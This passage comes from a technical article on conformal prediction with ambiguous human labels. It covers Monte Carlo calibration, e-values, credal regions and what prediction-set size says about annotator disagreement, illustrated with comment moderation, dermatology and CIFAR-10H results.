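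Averaging the p-values can at most double the miss rate, from α to 2α. Let f(p) = 2 − p/α where that is positive and 0 elsewhere. For a p-value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean of f is the area of a triangle with height 2 and base 2α, which is 2α. Because f is convex, the average of f over the p-values is at least f(α) = 1 whenever the average p-value is α or less. This average of f is nonnegative and has a mean of at most 2α, so it reaches 1 with probability at most 2α. The set therefore misses the label with probability at most 2α.

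### A proof of the full guarantee

In practice, the coverage of Monte Carlo conformal prediction is close to 1 − α, as Stutz and colleagues found in their tests. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, call the reason for this an open problem, but Lee and colleagues answer it with a theorem. Their method weights the scores so that each input counts equally, then takes a quantile as the threshold. They prove that this method has coverage of at least 1 − α, and when each input has m labels, its threshold is the same as the Monte Carlo threshold.

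In the example, suppose we also draw two labels for the new comment, one of which is the label we want to cover. That gives ten comments with two scores each. The comments are exchangeable, and so are the two draws within each comment, so the score of the label we want to cover is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. The set misses the label only if at most two of the 18 calibration scores are at or below this score. In that case, the score is among the lowest four of the 20, even if the new comment's other score is also below it. The chance of that is at most 4/20, or 0.2, which is α.

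The factor of two arises because the proof allows for every possible dependence between p-values, including the contrived one above. The p-values in Monte Carlo conformal prediction can't depend on each other in that way. Lee and colleagues prove the same for repeated subsampling, an older method from *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) that averages p-values over random picks of one observation per group. For annotated inputs, the method amounts to drawing labels from the vote fractions.

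Their version also needs no random draws. It gives every annotation a weight of 1 / ((n + 1) × the number of annotations for that input) and reserves a weight of 1/(n + 1) for the new input. If our comment were in the calibration set, its votes of 6, 3 and 1 would give "civil", "rude" and "threatening" weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each divided by n + 1. The threshold is the highest score for which the weights of all annotations with lower scores, plus the reserved weight, total no more than α. Without random draws, two teams with the same data would get the same sets. This version seems the best choice when a dataset has individual votes.

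Repeated labels also allow a stronger guarantee, and Lee and colleagues give a second procedure that provides it by controlling the average squared miss rate. A method that misses 20% of labels on every comment has the same average miss rate as one that misses no labels on 80% of comments and all labels on the other 20%, but its average squared miss rate is 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the other method. In their simulations, the second procedure made the sets much wider when the model fitted badly and only slightly wider when the model was accurate.

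A platform may also have a few readers' labels for a new comment and want to predict the next one. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to groups, such as this comment, that already have some observations.

### Splitting the calibration data again

Stutz and colleagues offer their own way to avoid the factor of two. They use one part of the calibration set to compute average p-values as before, and the other to learn how these averages are distributed. For each input in the second part, they draw a label and compute its average p-value against the first part. The corrected p-value for a new input's candidate label is the share of these averages at or below the candidate's own average p-value.

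This share is an estimate, so the procedure adds a safety margin of √(log(2/δ) / (2r)), where r is the number of inputs in the second part and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is off by more than the margin. The coverage is then at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this lower bound is 89.1%.

The margin can make the sets much larger. With r = 500 and δ = 0.01 it is 0.073, so at α = 0.1 a label is left out of the set only if its share is 0.027 or less. With r = 100 the margin is 0.163, which is more than α, so the set always contains every label. In their tests, Stutz and colleagues saw no significant difference in set size with the correction, but coverage varied slightly more. Given the proof by Lee and colleagues, there is little reason to give up calibration data for the correction.

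### The dermatology study

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on 1,949 cases from the dermatology dataset, which has 419 possible conditions. They used inverse rank normalisation to turn the dermatologists' rankings into distributions. The classifier's three most probable conditions included the dermatologists' top-ranked condition in 72.6% of cases, so they set a coverage target of 73% to make the results comparable.

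In one split of the data into calibration and test cases, sets calibrated on the top-ranked condition had an aggregated coverage of only 62%. Over 100 random splits, Monte Carlo calibration with ten draws per case reached the 73% target on average. The mean set size rose from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The smaller sets could leave out melanoma even when dermatologists had listed it.

Monte Carlo calibration changes only the threshold, so the larger sets come from adding the labels that the classifier ranks next. Calibrating on votes with a high enough target would produce the same sets, but a team would need the dermatologists' full rankings to know which target to choose. The larger sets also explain why the voted coverage rose along with the aggregated coverage, leaving the gap between them about the same.

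The 73% refers to labels drawn from these rank-based distributions, not to dermatologists' first choices. It is low for a medical tool. Some of the sets missed conditions the dermatologists considered likely, and Stutz and colleagues suggest a 90% target for such cases.

Aggregated coverage also applies to only one sampled label at a time. In another test, Stutz and colleagues used images with up to two overlaid digits and treated both digits as equally probable labels. The sets reached their 90% coverage target, but the set for one image with two digits contained only one of the digits. A user who needs every label that some annotator would give therefore needs a stronger guarantee than aggregated coverage.

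### Taking the largest p-value

Another way to combine draws is to use the largest of a label's m p-values instead of their average. The resulting set is the union of the m sets that the draws would give separately. Each of those sets has coverage of at least 1 − α, so their union does too, regardless of how the draws depend on each other.

The union is at least as large as each individual set. In the table, the two draws have thresholds of 0.07 and 0.26, and the union uses the lower one. A label with a probability of 0.10 would be in the union but not in the Monte Carlo set, which has a threshold of 0.12. With more draws, an unusually low threshold is more likely, so the union tends to get larger as m increases, while the average stabilizes.

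In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) used the largest p-value because they wanted the 1 − α guarantee and had too few images for another split. Their dataset has 1,256 images of galaxies, which astronomers sort into two main types and a hybrid by the shape of their radio emission. Eight astronomers provided new labels, which brought the average to 4.7 labels per image, including the original. The researchers used an eighth of the images for calibration and drew 100 labels for each of those.

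Several of the astronomers said that they chose the second type by default when an image was too blurred to classify, so such an image could get a unanimous label even though everyone was unsure. Walls and colleagues warn that this may have made the sets too small and the coverage too low. The guarantee still holds for the labels that these astronomers would record, including the defaults, but it doesn't cover the uncertainty they left unrecorded, and no choice of p-value can recover that. The researchers suggest asking annotators how confident they are and collecting more labels per image.

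The largest p-value is more useful when annotators belong to different groups. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, study it for data from several sources, such as hospitals, where nobody knows which source a new case will resemble. Their method calibrates on each source separately and takes the union of the resulting prediction sets, which has coverage of at least 1 − α for every source.

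Groups of annotators can also be sources in this sense. In the earlier example, where half the annotators are moderators and half are ordinary users, the set {civil, rude} covers 90% of the combined labels for our comment, but 95% of the moderators' labels and only 85% of the users'. Calibrating on the combined labels would hide such differences. Calibrating a set for each group and taking the union would guarantee both groups at least 90% coverage, on average over comments. Yang and Jin acknowledge that the union can be large if the sets overlap little, and they train a score across all the sources to keep it small.

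### E-values

Gauthier and colleagues replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative random variable with expected value at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The set of labels with e-values below 1/α therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α.

To compute one, let S be the log loss of a label, −log q, and let Sᵢ be the log loss of the label drawn for calibration input i. The e-value of a candidate label for the new input is its loss divided by the average loss over all n + 1 inputs:

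e = S / [(S₁ + … + Sₙ + S) / (n + 1)]

If the candidate is the new input's actual label, all n + 1 losses are exchangeable. Dividing each loss by their average gives n + 1 ratios that average 1, so each has an expected value of 1. Averaging such ratios over m draws also gives an expected value of 1, even if they are dependent, so the averaged e-value keeps the 1 − α guarantee without any correction.

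The guarantee is 1 − α, with no factor of two, but actual coverage can be much higher because Markov's inequality is usually far from tight. In the table, the nine losses add up to 7.56 for the first draw and 5.39 for the second. For our comment, "threatening" has a loss of 3.00, which gives e-values of 2.84 and 3.57. Their average, 3.21, is below the cut-off of 1/0.2 = 5, so the set contains all three labels, while the Monte Carlo set contains two.

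With a large calibration set, the prediction set excludes a label only if the label's loss is at least about 1/α times the average loss. If the average loss is 0.6 and α = 0.1, the label's loss must be at least about 6, meaning the model gives it a probability of roughly 0.25% or less.

Gauthier and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10H, using the 857 images on which at least two labels each had at least a tenth of the votes. Their classifier was right on 71.4% of these images, and they set the coverage target at 70%. Over 200 random splits, the e-value sets had about 90% coverage, while the Monte Carlo sets had close to 70% and were smaller. For both methods, coverage and set size varied less with 20 draws per image than with one.

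They mention that a user who needs a proven coverage of 70% from p-values could set α to 0.15, so that 1 − 2α is 0.70, but the actual coverage would then be about 85%. The theorem by Lee and colleagues makes this adjustment unnecessary, which removes the main argument for e-values in this setting. E-values still have an advantage when the user wants to choose α after seeing the data. For example, a moderator with time to consider only two labels could fix the set size at two and look up the smallest α that allows it. E-values then give a weaker guarantee, that the miss rate divided by the chosen α is at most 1 on average. Ordinary conformal sets offer no such guarantee when α depends on the data.

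### When the labels are noisy and not ambiguous

Conformal methods for noisy labels instead assume that each input has one correct label, which annotators sometimes get wrong, and they aim to cover that label. The two kinds of method can give opposite answers on the same data.

Suppose there are two classes, 20% of recorded labels differ from the majority label, and the classifier always gives the majority label a probability of 0.95. In calibration on the recorded labels, a fifth of the scores are 0.05, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.05 and every prediction set contains both labels.

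If the 20% are mistakes, these sets are needlessly large. Let r be the coverage of recorded labels at some threshold, s the average set size, and ε the error rate, and assume that errors are equally likely for every input. The correct label is in the set with some probability c. Since the set sizes average s, the wrong label is in it with probability s − c. Recorded labels are correct with probability 1 − ε, so r = (1 − ε)c + ε(s − c), and therefore

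c = (r − εs) / (1 − 2ε)

At a threshold of 0.95, each set contains one label, so s = 1 and r = 0.8. With ε = 0.2, this gives c = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1. The correction has halved the size of the sets, and they still always contain the correct label.

If the 20% are instead careful readers who see the input differently, the same correction excludes them from the guarantee. One-label sets then cover only 80% of readers when the user asked for 90%, and the larger sets were correct. The recorded labels are identical in both cases, so the decision to apply the correction has to be based on evidence about why annotators disagree.

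*Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) goes further by using unlabeled calibration inputs. Its proof assumes that each input has one fixed but unknown label and estimates that label's score from the classifier's own prediction. This assumption doesn't hold for a comment whose annotators split 60/30/10 across three labels.

A skin lesion has a correct label, but a correction that assumes annotators make occasional random mistakes is unsafe here too, because several dermatologists can make the same mistake on the same lesion. For the lesions that most dermatologists called melanoma in the study by Hekler and colleagues, a set containing only "melanoma" would have a voted coverage of 100% but would contain the biopsy result only 66% of the time. A patient who wants a 90% guarantee about the disease needs sets calibrated on biopsy results.

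## Conformal regions that cover the label distribution itself

A prediction set such as {civil, rude} looks the same whether readers split 85 to 5 between the two labels or 45 to 45. Conformal prediction can also cover the label distribution itself. The calibration data pair each input with a label distribution, and the output is a credal set, which is a set of candidate distributions for the new input. The credal set contains the true label distribution with probability at least 1 − α, for an α the user picks.

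With three classes, we can draw every distribution as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents complete agreement on one label, the centre represents an even split, and a credal set is a region of the triangle.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, adapt split conformal prediction to this target:

1. Train a classifier, preferably on label distributions, although ordinary labels also work.
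2. For each of n calibration inputs, compute a score that is higher the worse the forecast fits the label distribution.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every distribution with a score at or below the threshold.

The simplest score is a distance, such as total variation. Suppose nine calibration comments have distances of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.31. For α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.15. If a well-trained classifier predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for our comment, the region contains every distribution within 0.15 of that prediction. It includes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which is 0.10 away, but not the one-hot distribution (1, 0, 0), which is 0.40 away. The region fills about 12% of the triangle, with probabilities from 0.45 to 0.75 for "civil", 0.15 to 0.45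 for "rude" and 0 to 0.25 for "threatening".

The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as for labels, and it is again an average over inputs.

A distance score gives every input a region of the same radius, even if the classifier has seen thousands of similar comments for one input and none for another. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore also train a network to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible label distribution. The score of a candidate λ is

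1 − (density at λ) / (highest density anywhere)

With parameters 7, 4 and 2, the density peaks at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The candidate (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has 79% of the peak density, so its score is 0.21. With parameters 61, 31 and 11, the peak is in the same place but much sharper, and the candidate's score is 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 would include the candidate only in the first case. So the network can produce narrow regions where it has learned the split well and wide ones elsewhere.

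### Coverage and size on ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H

On ChaosNLI, Javanmardi and colleagues calibrated on 500 pairs, tested on another 500, and used the rest to train a small network on fixed embeddings from a pretrained language model. Over ten random splits, average coverage matched or exceeded the targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. To measure size, they laid a grid over the triangle and counted the share of grid points inside each region. These are the shares for three pairs at the 80% target:

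| Statement to judge | Total variation | KL divergence | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The women are drinking water | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| People are screaming | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| The shot snaps at "a boarder of snow" | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The Dirichlet score gave by far the smallest region for two of the pairs and the largest for the other. The total variation regions are wide. A region that fills a third of the triangle must have a radius of at least 0.23, so a label's probability could be 23 percentage points above or below the forecast.

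For CIFAR-10H, they trained a network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, then calibrated on 9,000 of the relabelled images and tested on the other 1,000. Regions for ten classes are hard to draw or measure on a grid, so they report ranges of entropy instead. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) reports coverage for both datasets. With targets of 90%, 80% and 70%, its total variation regions contained the human vote fractions for 90%, 80% and 70% of the CIFAR-10H images, and for 89%, 79% and 70% of the ChaosNLI pairs.

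### What the position and size of a region mean

A region can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A small region near the centre of the triangle means that readers disagree and the classifier has learned how they disagree. A small region at a corner means that readers agree. A large region anywhere in the triangle means that the classifier has not estimated the split precisely.

A common way to quantify this is to take the highest entropy in the region as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, entropy in the region around (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) ranges from 0.51, at (0.75, 0.25, 0), to 0.97, at (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). Whenever the region contains the label distribution, this range contains the distribution's entropy, so its coverage is at least as high as the region's.

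The split into two parts is less trustworthy. The table uses a radius of 0.15 for three forecasts.

| Forecast | Share of the triangle | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 13.5% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 12% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | 4% | 0 | 0.58 |

The smallest region has the largest epistemic uncertainty, because entropy changes fastest near the corners. Javanmardi and colleagues saw this pattern on real data, where most of the distance scores gave low epistemic uncertainty only alongside high aleatoric uncertainty. They suggest dividing each distance by the entropy of the forecast plus a small constant, which shrinks the regions near the corners. With a constant of 0.1, the radius for the last forecast in the table would be about a third of the radius for the forecast above it.

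### When vote fractions replace the true distribution

Real calibration sets contain vote fractions rather than label distributions, so the guarantee applies to the vote fractions that a new panel of the same size would produce. Javanmardi and colleagues expect the regions to cover the true distribution as well, since sampling error tends to increase the calibration scores and widen the regions. In simulations with 1, 5, 10 or 100 votes per input, the regions covered the true distributions at the target rate in almost every setting, but they were very large when inputs had few votes. For one input with three classes and a 95% target, the total variation region filled the whole triangle of possible distributions with one vote per input, 64% of it with ten votes and 6% with a hundred.

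Wider regions are not guaranteed, though. Suppose 95% of readers would call each comment civil, three readers label each one, and the classifier always gives "civil" a probability of 1. All three readers choose "civil" for 86% of the comments, and the distance for those comments is zero. With α = 0.2 and a large calibration set, the threshold is therefore zero, so each region contains only (1, 0) and excludes the true distribution, (0.95, 0.05).

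A correction restores the guarantee if, for every input, the score computed from the vote fractions differs from the score computed from the true distribution by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The user calibrates at the stricter error rate (α − δ) / (1 − δ) and adds ε to the threshold. If the score from the vote fractions is within the original threshold and the two scores differ by less than ε, the score from the true distribution must be within the enlarged threshold.

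The published proof has a small gap because it assumes that large errors are no more common among inputs whose vote fractions fall inside the region than among inputs in general. Calibrating at α − δ avoids this assumption, since the chance of a miss is then at most (α − δ) + δ = α. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this lowers the calibration error rate only from 0.053 to 0.050.

Choosing ε matters more. For total variation, the score can't change by more than the distance between the vote fractions and the true distribution, so a bound on sampling error is enough to set ε. With three classes and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound, gives ε = 0.15 for a hundred votes and 0.49 for ten. In our example, the first value would double the radius and the second would more than quadruple it. An exact calculation would give somewhat smaller values, but the correction clearly makes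 the regions much larger for a typical dataset. For noise that doesn't come from counting votes, Javanmardi and colleagues don't specify how to choose ε and δ.

### A region with a straight edge

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, use a score that is linear in the candidate distribution λ:

score(λ) = Σₖ λₖ qₖ

where q is the classifier's forecast. This is the chance that a label drawn from λ matches one drawn from the forecast, so high scores now mean a good fit. The threshold τ is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest calibration score, and the region contains every λ with a score of at least τ.

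Suppose τ = 0.4 and the forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The candidate (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.43, so it is inside the region, while (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) scores 0.33 and is outside. The region is the part of the triangle on one side of a straight line, and the region's corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4).

The region is convex because the score of a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their scores, so if both scores are at least τ, the mixture's score is too. The region is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, because the score is continuous and distributions that score exactly τ are included.

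The linear score is always highest at a corner of the triangle, which is a serious drawback for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Here (1, 0, 0) scores 0.6, while the forecast scores 0.46. Any region that isn't empty therefore contains the one-hot distribution for the predicted label, so the lowest entropy in the region is zero. Caprio and colleagues found no aleatoric uncertainty in two dermatology cases and explained that more data might still reveal a single correct label, but the score would have given the same result for any input, however much the doctors disagreed. Javanmardi and colleagues tested an equivalent score on ChaosNLI and warned that it favours corners and can exclude the classifier's forecast.

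### From a region to a smallest label set

The region is more useful as a step towards a label set. The lower probability of a set of labels is the smallest probability that any distribution in the region assigns to that set. It is 0.6 for {civil, rude}, at the corner (0.6, 0, 0.4), and 1/3 for both {civil} and {civil, threatening}. The smallest set that covers at least 60% of readers under every distribution in the region is {civil, rude}.

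An older method found the most probable labels for each distribution and returned their union. For the distribution (0.58, 0.10, 0.32), which is also in the region, "civil" alone falls short of 60%, so the method adds "threatening". For other distributions it adds "rude", and the union contains all three labels. The smallest set with enough probability under every distribution can never be larger than this union, because the union also meets that requirement.

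The region contains the label distribution with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, a label set with required lower probability 1 − δ contains the labels that at least a fraction 1 − δ of readers would give. The set therefore contains the next reader's label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is about 90% when α = δ = 0.05. As with Monte Carlo calibration, this guarantee holds even with few votes per input.

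Caprio and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, on 1,947 dermatology cases with three risk levels, and on 3,000 CIFAR-10H images of aeroplanes, cars and birds. They used 20 random splits and overall coverage targets from 70% to 95%. Both methods exceeded the targets, and the new sets were smaller in most settings. Caprio and colleagues attribute the exceptions, such as the artificial data at the 80% target, to the coarse grid used to approximate the region. Assigning more of the permitted error to α than to δ usually gave smaller sets.

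However, the baseline was weak. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that conformal sets calibrated directly on labels were already generally smaller than those of the older method, but they left these sets out of the comparison. Their printed algorithm can also miss the smallest set when there are four or more labels. It sorts the candidate sets by lower probability, in ascending order, and returns the first that reaches the target. If the region contained only (0.86, 0.09, 0.03, 0.02) and the target were 0.9, the algorithm would return the first, third and fourth labels, with a total probability of 0.91, even though the first two labels alone have a total of 0.95.

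### Label sets with a guarantee for each input

Ordinary conformal sets can reach 90% coverage overall while falling short on many inputs. In a *probly* benchmark (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), four standard methods covered about 90% of labels on the MiceBone image dataset, but their sets captured at least 90% of the annotators' votes on only 74–79% of images.

Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues use credal sets to address this. For each label k, they choose a probability bₖ of including it in the prediction set. They minimise the expected size of the prediction set, Σₖ bₖ, while keeping Σₖ bₖ pₖ at least 1 − α for every distribution p in the credal set. They only need to check this condition at the corners of the credal set, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

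For the total variation region around (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), "threatening" could have probability up to 0.25. With a 90% target, the solution always includes "civil" and "rude" and includes "threatening" 60% of the time. The worst-case coverage is 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.90, and the expected set size is 2.6. If we knew the forecast was exactly right, {civil, rude} would be enough.

The guarantee depends on what we know about the credal sets:

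| Credal sets | Extra calibration | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Always contain the label distribution | None | Coverage of at least 1 − α on every input |
| Contain it with probability 1 − ε | None | Coverage of at least 1 − α on a share 1 − ε of inputs |
| May or may not contain it | Inputs with label distributions | Coverage of at least 1 − α with probability 1 − β, where the user chooses β |

Conformal regions belong in the middle row. The last row suits methods that train on ordinary labels, such as those in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) and *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), whose credal sets must be larger to cover more of the human distributions. For that row, the method raises the required coverage inside the linear program until enough calibration inputs reach 1 − α. The resulting guarantee doesn't require the credal sets to be valid.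 Without this step, sets from one ensemble reached 90% coverage on only 52% of CIFAR-10H images and 61% of ChaosNLI pairs.

The next table compares label sets from conformal regions with sets from an ordinary classifier that Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues calibrated directly for coverage on individual inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10H: inputs with 90% coverage | CIFAR-10H: set size | ChaosNLI: inputs with 90% coverage | ChaosNLI: set size |
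|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% regions | 97% | 6.55 | 98% | 2.69 |
| 80% regions | 93% | 1.72 | 95% | 2.67 |
| 70% regions | 84% | 1.18 | 92% | 2.63 |
| Direct calibration | 90% | 1.40 | 91% | 2.39 |

The 90% regions on CIFAR-10H produced sets with more than six of the ten labels, although people rarely disagree about these images. This is probably because the regions have a large radius. Once the radius exceeds 0.1, any of the nine other classes could have a probability above 10%, even if the network is certain of its answer, so all nine need some chance of inclusion. Requiring valid regions is also stricter than necessary, because the sets can cover enough readers even when the region misses the label distribution. The two approaches used different ensembles, but this evidence suggests that a project that only needs label sets should calibrate them directly.

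Credal sets from ensembles did not clearly reduce set size either. After calibration, the linear program gave average sizes of 1.45 and 2.40 on the two datasets, compared with 1.40 and 2.39 for the ordinary classifier. With heavy noise added to the CIFAR-10 images, both methods reached 90% coverage on only 57% of images, because the calibration images no longer resembled the new ones.

### When to use a region and when to use a label set

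A region is useful when the best action depends on the probabilities. Suppose again that leaving up a rude or threatening comment incurs a loss of 5 and a review incurs a loss of 1. In the total variation region around (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the combined probability of "rude" and "threatening" ranges from 0.25 to 0.55, so leaving the comment up has an expected loss between 1.25 and 2.75. Review is therefore better under every distribution in the region. The label set {civil, rude} wouldn't be enough to choose between the two actions because it doesn't include probabilities.

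For a forecast of (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), the same radius gives an expected loss between 0 and 1.25 for leaving the comment up. Leaving it up is the better choice under the forecast alone, with an expected loss of 0.5, but review has the lower worst-case expected loss. A cautious platform can choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. With a conformal region, the true expected loss exceeds the calculated worst case with probability at most α. But if the regions are wide, this rule sends nearly every comment to review. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to put extra weight on the largest losses.

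The size of a region can also guide data collection. A large region suggests more training examples of that kind might help, while a small one near the centre of the simplex suggests they wouldn't. This requires a score that adapts to the input, such as the Dirichlet score, because regions with a fixed radius are the same size for every input.

It also matters whose distribution the region covers. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) calibrates a small model's regions to contain a larger model's forecast, so the guarantee doesn't extend to human readers. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) derive credal sets from ordinary conformal p-values. These sets summarise total uncertainty and don't separate disagreement among readers from the classifier's epistemic uncertainty.

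Label sets work better than regions when the user needs a shortlist, such as the conditions a dermatologist should rule out, or when there are too many classes to inspect a region. They also need far less annotation. Monte Carlo calibration works with a single randomly chosen reader per input, whereas a region calibrated on single votes may fill the whole triangle.

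## What the size of a prediction set says about ambiguity

If a conformal method returns {civil} for one comment and {civil, rude, threatening} for another, readers may disagree more about the second, but the evidence for this is limited. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people who used prediction sets to label the emotions in short texts were less accurate when the sets were larger. The larger sets may themselves have lowered accuracy, because participants could see them and a longer list of suggestions is less helpful even for an easy text.

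A larger set also roughly indicates more ambiguity for an ideal method that knows every label distribution and returns the smallest set covering at least 90% of readers. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), such sets should be larger where the entropy is higher, but there are exceptions. The distribution (0.78, 0.11, 0.11) needs all three labels to reach 90%, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) needs only two, although its entropy is slightly higher (0.693 against 0.679). Set size reliably shows which of two inputs is more ambiguous only if one input has the larger ideal set at every error rate. Its label distribution is then more spread out, meaning that for every k, its k most likely labels have no more total probability than the other input's k most likely labels.

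Real methods don't know the label distributions, and they guarantee coverage only on average over inputs.

### Coverage on clear and contested comments

Suppose a platform has clear comments and contested ones. Every reader calls the clear ones civil, and the classifier gives "civil" a probability of 1. Readers of the contested ones split 50/50 between "civil" and "rude", and the classifier gives these labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which is nearly right. The platform calibrates a threshold on many sampled labels with α = 0.1 and returns every label whose probability reaches it.

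| Share of contested comments | Threshold | Set for clear comments | Set for contested comments | Coverage, clear | Coverage, contested | Coverage, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 | {civil} | empty | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| 16% | 0.55 | {civil} | {civil} | 100% | 50% | 92% |
| 30% | 0.45 | {civil} | {civil, rude} | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, 8% of the calibration scores are 0.45, another 8% are 0.55 and the rest are 1. The threshold is the 10th percentile, 0.55, so "rude" is left out. Overall coverage is 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92. The procedure is valid, yet it misses the label given by half the readers of every contested comment, and both kinds of comment get a set of one label. In the first row, the contested comments get the smallest sets, and an exact forecast of (0.5, 0.5) wouldn't change that. The forecast for a contested comment is the same in all three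 rows, so the size of its set depends on how many other contested comments the platform has.

No method can repair this completely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that it is impossible to guarantee exact coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) aims to approximate such coverage with adaptive prediction sets (APS), a method that adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. In the example, APS returns both labels for the contested comments in every row. But it depends on the forecasts, so a classifier that gives one label a high probability for a contested comment can still produce a set with only that label.

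Uneven coverage also occurs on real images. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that overall coverage met the target on a collection of skin photographs, but that coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

Average set size is easier to interpret. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) gives each set a loss equal to its size, plus a penalty of 1/λ if it misses the label. If the forecasts are exact, the set with the lowest expected loss contains every label whose probability is at least λ, which is the threshold rule again. For the comment with the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and λ = 0.2, that set is {civil, rude}, with an expected loss of 2 + 0.1/0.2 = 2.5. Extra information about the inputs, such as a sharper image, lowers the average loss. Calibration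 keeps the average miss rate near α, so the sets get smaller on average, apart from errors in the model and the calibration. The miss rate can still differ between individual inputs. In the middle row of the table, the clear and contested comments have sets of the same size but miss rates of 0 and 0.5.

### Set size and the number of human labels

Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested the common reading on four image datasets with five to about fifty annotators per image. They trained eight kinds of neural network and built prediction sets with the threshold rule, APS, and RAPS (a version of APS that penalises large sets). They calculated the rank correlation between the size of each set and the number of different labels annotators gave the image. The table gives the range over the eight networks.

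| Dataset | Classes | Threshold rule | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| MLRSNet (aerial photographs) | 46 | −0.01 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| FER+ (facial expressions) | 7 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| ImageNet-ReaL (everyday photographs) | 1,000 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 |

Hagos and Lundström describe most of these correlations as weak or very weak. Set size correlated much more strongly with the entropy of the network's own forecast, at roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on the last two datasets. This is unsurprising, since the methods compute the sets from the forecasts.

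The number of different labels is a crude measure of ambiguity because one careless vote among fifty can raise it as much as real disagreement does. Where vote counts were available, Hagos and Lundström also used the entropy of the votes. The correlations with entropy were only slightly higher, at 0.03 to 0.27 on CIFAR-10H and 0.19 to 0.46 on FER+.

In two of the datasets, images often have several labels because they show several things, not because annotators were in doubt. Annotators of one aerial photograph named an airplane, an airport, buildings, cars, pavement and trees, all of which can be present at once. The ImageNet-ReaL annotators likewise marked every listed object they could see. FER+ is a fairer test because its annotators chose between emotions, and its correlations are among the highest.

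The standard of comparison is also too strict. Slides that Hagos and Lundström presented in 2026 list 1.0 as the ideal correlation in every case, but the threshold rule returned an average of only 1.04 labels per image on CIFAR-10H. If 4% of the sets have two labels and the rest have one, the rank correlation with vote entropy can't exceed about 0.35, even if the two-label sets are exactly those for the 4% most contested images. The observed correlations for this rule, at most 0.16, are still well below that limit.

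Hagos and Lundström also compared the labels in each prediction set with the labels people gave. On CIFAR-10H, about 97% of the labels in the threshold-rule sets were ones that some annotator had chosen, but the sets contained only about 66% of the annotators' labels. Many of the missing labels were probably stray clicks, which a good set should leave out. With APS on FER+, the two figures were about 75% and 78%. On ImageNet-ReaL, the threshold-rule sets contained nearly 90% of the human labels, but between 24% and 43% of the labels in the sets were ones that no annotator had given.

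They conclude that the sets differ substantially from the human labels, partly because exact matches were rare. But they seem to have swapped the columns for exact matches and for the average share of wrong labels. As printed, some of the ImageNet-ReaL sets would have hundreds of wrong labels per image. If the columns are switched back, about 43% of the CIFAR-10H sets match the human labels exactly, instead of 10%.

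### The radio galaxy study

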